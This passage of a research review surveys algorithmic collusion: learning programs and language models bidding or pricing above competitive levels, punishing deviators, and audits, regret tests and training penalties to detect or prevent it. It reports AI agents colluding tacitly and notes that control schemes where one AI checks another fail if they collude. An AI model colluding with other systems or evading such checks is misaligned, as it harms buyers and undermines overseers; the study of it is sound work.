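For the changing values in these Q-learning and bandit experiments, theory predicts the same revenue in first-price and second-price auctions. The lower first-price revenue therefore departs from equilibrium, but it doesn't show that bidders held prices down together. Across both formats, median revenue was 1 percent above the equilibrium prediction with LinUCB and about 10 percent above it with Thompson Sampling. Part of the gap between formats may come from bidders paying too much in second-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly equal revenue in the two formats with Thompson Sampling, though the two studies implemented the method differently.

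Pacing programs behave differently because they aim for a spending target rather than profit. When a pacing program has money left over, it raises its bids, even if winning at a lower price would be more profitable. In a first-price auction, it pays the full higher bid when it wins. This fits Rawat's finding that, with the controller, the first-price advantage came mostly in runs with large budgets. Moving from small to large budgets raised revenue by 94 percent of its average with one pacing method and 72 percent with the other, far more than any change of auction format did.

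Rawat concludes that attracting more bidders, or loosening their budgets, raises revenue more than changing the auction format does. This is sound advice for a seller but weak evidence about collusion, because adding bidders raises revenue even when nobody colludes. When values vary independently between 0 and 1, equilibrium revenue rises from 0.33 with two bidders to 0.60 with four.

### Generators selling electricity

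Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated a procurement auction with four generators on a seven-node network. The market operator bought power to meet a fixed demand at the lowest total cost that the offers and the transmission lines allowed. Each generator's offer started at its true cost and rose with output, and its program set how steeply it rose. The programs used neural networks instead of tables and had a discount factor of 0.99. They could remember earlier prices and profits but didn't see their rivals' offers.

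Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether the lines had limits. Prices rose further above the competitive level when the lines had limits, but this alone doesn't indicate collusion. If a line is full, nearby customers have to buy from a local generator, which can charge more without any help from its rivals. The researchers therefore picked three suspicious cases and applied three criteria:

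- **Punishment of deviation.** As in Calvano and colleagues' deviation test, they forced one generator to pursue immediate profit and checked whether its rivals made it worse off by cutting their offers for a while.
- **Dependence on foresight and memory.** They retrained the programs with a very low discount factor and hardly any memory, which should make offers more competitive.
- **Deviations that pay only briefly.** They let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable offer. The first to deviate should gain initially but end up earning less than before.

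The researchers judged that both low-demand cases met all three criteria and that the medium-demand case met none. In one low-demand case, all three rivals punished the deviating generator. In the other, only two did, but that was enough to make the deviation costly. In the medium-demand case, the deviating generator kept its gains, so network limits probably caused the high price there.

The second criterion is less convincing than this summary suggests. Under this criterion, programs without foresight or memory should make lower offers. They didn't do so consistently, although the punishment did disappear. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support and accept that the network limits also helped to keep prices high. The low-demand cases combine ordinary market power with behaviour that looks like tacit collusion, and the study doesn't establish how much each adds to the price.

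During training, the part of each program that evaluated its decisions could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors might not have. The programs acted separately once trained, but companies that train their software independently might not reach the same result. Even so, the study comes closer to the strict definition of collusion than the memoryless auction simulations do, because the rivals responded to the deviation itself and then relented.

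### Language models as bidders

A language model can learn to bid without hundreds of thousands of auctions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mainly studied pricing, but they also tested GPT-4 in the two-bidder first-price auction. In each of 24 runs, two copies of the model bid against each other in 300 auctions. Each copy received its valuation v, the results of up to 100 previous auctions and notes it had written for itself. After every auction, it was told the minimum bid that would have won.

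All the models had instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. Half also got a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments and higher profits when they win, and the other half got a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Models with the first reminder often bid well below the item's value, v, and earned an average of 0.115v per auction. Those with the second bid almost the full value and earned 0.006v. Since the two bidders' profits add up to the value minus the price, the average price was about 0.77v with the first reminder and 0.99v with the second.

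Bids stayed low under one set of instructions, though not nearly as low as the original Q-learners' 0.24. Telling the models the minimum winning bid didn't keep bids from staying low. Q-learners needed hindsight updating to benefit from similar information, but a language model can use it in other ways or ignore it.

This is bid suppression, but Fish and colleagues did not run a deviation test in the auctions, so it isn't clear that the models were colluding in the strict sense. A reminder that low bids are profitable could make a model bid low without taking into account how its rival would respond. The auction data also date from March 2024 and come from GPT-4-0613, which is now several generations old. Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with the much newer GPT-5.2, and prices were still about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

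## How can collusion be detected, and what can be done about it?

If two programs both bid 0.30 for an item worth 1, the auctioneer loses the same amount whether or not either program would punish the other for bidding more. Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion when neither would punish a higher bid.

### High prices with and without punishment

The economist Joseph Harrington, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), takes the strict view that collusion requires punishment. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call collusion genuine if high prices depend on punishment, and spurious if programs keep prices high only because they miss chances to earn more.

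They showed the difference by simulating two Q-learning sellers of an identical product that cost 1 to supply and that customers would buy at any price up to 2. Sellers without memory settled on prices well above cost when their estimates started unrealistically high and they did not explore at random. When their estimates started at realistic levels and they explored at random, they almost always reached the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. Sellers that remembered the last prices and gave enough weight to future profits kept prices high even with random exploration, and they punished deviations. By this classification, the low first-price bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations are spurious, because those programs had no memory, started with very high estimates and explored little.

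On the other view, high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning process produces them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason for looking only at outcomes: nobody can reliably tell why a language model chose a price.

Outcomes are enough to measure the harm, but the remedy depends on whether learning errors or punishment keep bids low. Revealing the minimum winning bid can correct out-of-date estimates, but it can also help bidders punish each other for bidding higher. If two bidders are tied at a low bid because of a learning error, either could earn more by bidding one step higher. Each has a reason to buy better software, although both will earn less once both have it. Bidders don't have that incentive if raising a bid would lead to punishment.

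Rawat also warns that budget pacing can produce low bids that look like collusion in revenue data. The two problems need opposite remedies, so an auctioneer who mistakes one for the other could switch to the wrong format.

### Forcing a deviation in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed an audit to tell enforced prices from unenforced ones. It extends Calvano and colleagues' 2020 deviation test to language models, whose answers vary from run to run. The main test has five steps:

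1. Copy a running market, including each program's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices.
2. In the copy, force one program to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, or to maximise its immediate profit. Leave the original alone.
3. Let both markets continue and compare the rival's prices. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that moves to 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full.
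4. Compare this response with that of a rival interested only in current profit, which in this game would follow 29 to 44 percent of a cut.
5. Check whether the deviating program earned less than its counterpart in the original market, over the period of the cut and the next four to eight.

Tran and Yu call the response punishment only if it exceeds the baseline in step 4 and the deviation is unprofitable. To check that the audit could tell the difference, they tested it on programs that couldn't collude and programs instructed to punish. They also multiplied all prices by ten, which shouldn't affect an equilibrium but exposes a model that is merely anchored on a particular number.

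In the pricing game, when a program deviated by cutting its price, Q-learners punished it with price cuts 1.3 times as large, and the deviation lost money.

Q-learners didn't punish deviations in a trading game where traders who privately know an asset's value earn more if they all trade less. They went 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet rivals didn't react to deviations, and deviating was profitable. Learners that ignored the future, and so had no reason to avoid punishment, traded even less. Tran and Yu attribute the reduced trading to a learning bias in which the program abandons large orders because they sometimes do badly by chance. Hindsight updating removed the bias, much as it raised first-price bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations.

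Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against each of two scripted rivals. The tit-for-tat rival copied the model's last price. The cheater undercut the monopoly price about half the time unless a price war deterred it. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run against each rival, with the gain or loss from a price cut measured in periods of competitive profit.

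| Rival in training | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 times | None | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.49 times | Matched in full | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profit. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to undercut, but it never punished undercutting, so its copy could have gained by cutting its price. The model trained against the cheater had learned to match cuts, but this result was fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced their prices, two of them narrowly, and in such pairs cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

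Other kinds of evidence were less reliable than the audit. Several untrained models wrote about price wars, but of the nine that Tran and Yu tested in pricing, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues had taken one firm's price following the other's as a sign of punishment, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model that considered only its current profit.

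The audit was tested on pricing and trading, not auctions. A first-price auction would need a different baseline, because a bidder interested only in current profit wants to be one step above its rival and would normally raise its bid by as much as the rival does. Matching a rival's deviation, which is strong evidence of punishment in the pricing game, could therefore be ordinary competition in the auction.

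If an auditor forced one of the memoryless Q-learning bidders to raise its bid from 0.30 to 0.35 for a single auction, its rival would lose and lower its estimated value of bidding 0.30 from 35 to 34.98. Unless its estimate for another bid was almost as high, the rival would bid 0.30 again, and the deviating bidder would have gained 0.30 without being punished.

### What a one-period deviation can miss

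Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether even the Q-learners in the pricing game enforce their prices. They trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' market and then switched learning off. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs and brought the usual response, but a forced price increase brought much the same response. In 89 percent of pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. The return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a strategy of punishing cheating.

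Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best sequence of prices against each rival's fixed strategy and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

This weakens the case that Q-learners punish, but doesn't settle it. To find the best sequence, a firm would have to know how its rival responds to all 225 pairs of past prices, which a real competitor wouldn't know. In five pairs of Q-learners trained until their strategies were stable, the gain fell to 10.4 percent. Calvano and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that a strategy can punish price increases and still be genuinely collusive, though they found it puzzling that programs learn to do so.

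If high prices depend on which programs are paired, changing the pairs should lower prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the average price fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. An auctioneer could try changing which bidders meet, but programs that keep learning can return to high prices.

### Testing a firm's own data

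A regulator usually can't copy a live market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a test that uses data from a single seller's algorithm. The test is based on regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another, given what its rivals did.

In the two-bidder auction, a program that always ties at 0.30 earns 0.35 on average. Bidding 0.35 instead would have earned 0.65, so its regret is 0.30 per auction. At the competitive benchmark of 0.95, no other bid would have earned more, so regret is zero. The test would flag the low bids whether they came from punishment or poor learning, which suits a regulator concerned with harm rather than its cause.

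Regret is difficult to assess because it depends on the seller's costs or, in an auction, on what the item is worth to the bidder. If the bidder claimed the item was worth only 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would look competitive, because raising it to 0.35 would leave no profit. The paper's experiments found that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices.

### Programs that can't sustain collusion

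Another approach is to restrict how programs learn. Nisan and Zerah identified a broad class of learners that can't sustain high prices in the standard pricing game. These learners avoid any action that has almost always done worse than one particular alternative.

An action is δ-dominated by an alternative if it has earned at least as much as that alternative in at most a fraction δ of rounds so far. A program is "domination-avoiding" if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, over a long enough run, it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds. Exp3 and many other standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, and programs that remember past prices can be too.

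The proof works by elimination. If one price does worse than another whatever the rival charges, both sellers almost stop using it. A price that was worthwhile only against the first then almost always does worse than some alternative, so the sellers drop it as well. In the pricing game, this continues until the only prices left are within about two grid steps of the competitive price.

Far-sighted Q-learning fails the condition because its term for future rewards can keep a program's price high even though a cut would have earned more in almost every round. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently sophisticated programs will also look ahead.

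The theorem behind the result about competitive prices covers any finite game, including auctions on the nineteen-bid grid. In the second-price auction, a bid of 0.05 always earns less than 0.95, so the programs eliminate it. Against the remaining bids, 0.10 always earns less than 0.95, so they eliminate it too, and they continue until only 0.95 remains.

In the first-price auction, the elimination never starts, because no bid earns more than another whatever the rival bids. If the rival bids 0.95, every lower bid earns nothing, so only 0.95 could always earn more than a lower bid. But if the rival bids 0.05, bidding 0.95 earns less than any other bid. Two domination-avoiding bidders couldn't both stay at 0.30 forever, because 0.35 would have earned either of them more every time, but the theorem doesn't determine where they would end up.

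Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a narrower 2022 proof by Deng and colleagues that fills part of this gap. In repeated first-price auctions with fixed values, learners that avoid bids with a poor average record reach a Nash equilibrium if at least two bidders share the highest value. This agrees with the simulations in which Exp3 bidders reached the equilibrium.

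Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, allow programs to look ahead but penalise retaliation. During training, they reduce a program's reward more the more its response to a rival's defection differs from its response to cooperation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough penalty prevents learning from settling on collusion that depends on punishment. The penalty also substantially reduced collusion in simulated price and quantity competition. However, it would do little about low bids by memoryless programs in first-price auctions, because those programs don't retaliate.

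### Telling language models not to collude

A language model can be told not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers this instruction without explaining how to avoid collusion. Patient pairs charged 57 percent above the competitive price without the instruction and 29 percent below the competitive price with it, which was close to cost.

The instruction stopped the high prices, but it didn't make the models compete normally. A firm that used it would give up nearly all its profit, and a regulator would struggle to check whether the firm was using it. Each condition had only five runs. Even without the instruction, GPT-5-mini pairs whose objective was current profit alone charged 29 percent less than the competitive price, so the model may be bad at finding that price.

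Mixing different kinds of sellers also lowered prices. In experiments with versions of DeepSeek-R1, two patient sellers charged 22 percent above the competitive price, compared with 10 percent for a patient and an impatient seller, and 2 percent for a patient seller facing a Q-learner that had stopped learning. But pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices.

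### What competition law covers

US law on collusion requires an agreement, and EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms. Rawat says this leaves the legal position of programs that suppress bids on their own unsettled.

Well-known cases about pricing software don't resolve the question. Trod and GBE, which both sold posters on Amazon, had an explicit agreement. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rents. According to Keppo and colleagues, the settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public information. Two advertisers that run separate learning programs may have neither an agreement nor shared private data.

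California and New York enacted laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025, and the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act was introduced in the US Senate in January of that year. Rules on shared software could matter for auctions if many advertisers use the same vendor's bidding tool, but they fit less well when each advertiser builds its own.

Hartline and colleagues criticise measures that try to suppress the exchange of information between algorithms. They proved that, in some games, programs from a broad class can't learn effectively without their own choices becoming informative about what their rivals will do. A ban on all implicit exchange could therefore prohibit programs that are competing. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real markets. Hartline and colleagues would prefer statistical tests of firms' data, legal protection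 for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors.

### Collusion as a multi-agent AI risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In collusion, systems cooperate where people want them to compete, and markets are the standard example. The other two failures are miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, in which systems with different goals fail to cooperate.

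Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Citing a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, they report that adoption raised margins by 9 percent in markets with more than one station and by 28 percent in markets with two. They say this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. The later published study found that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted algorithms, which points to weaker competition. But as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023, studies of this kind typically can't identify what keeps prices high.

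Hammond and colleagues call for general methods of detecting collusion, including tools that examine a system's goals from the inside. They found even less work on preventing collusion, and most of that dealt with narrow economic settings. They also connect collusion to AI safety, because some methods for controlling advanced AI rely on one system checking another and could fail if the two colluded.

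Auction simulations provide evidence that the rules of a market can matter as much as the programs in it. The same Q-learners bid competitively under second-price rules and far lower under first-price rules. An auctioneer can change those rules without proving that anyone broke the law. The simulations also show that programs can reach jointly profitable bids without memory, messages or punishment, so monitoring their communications would not be enough to catch them.
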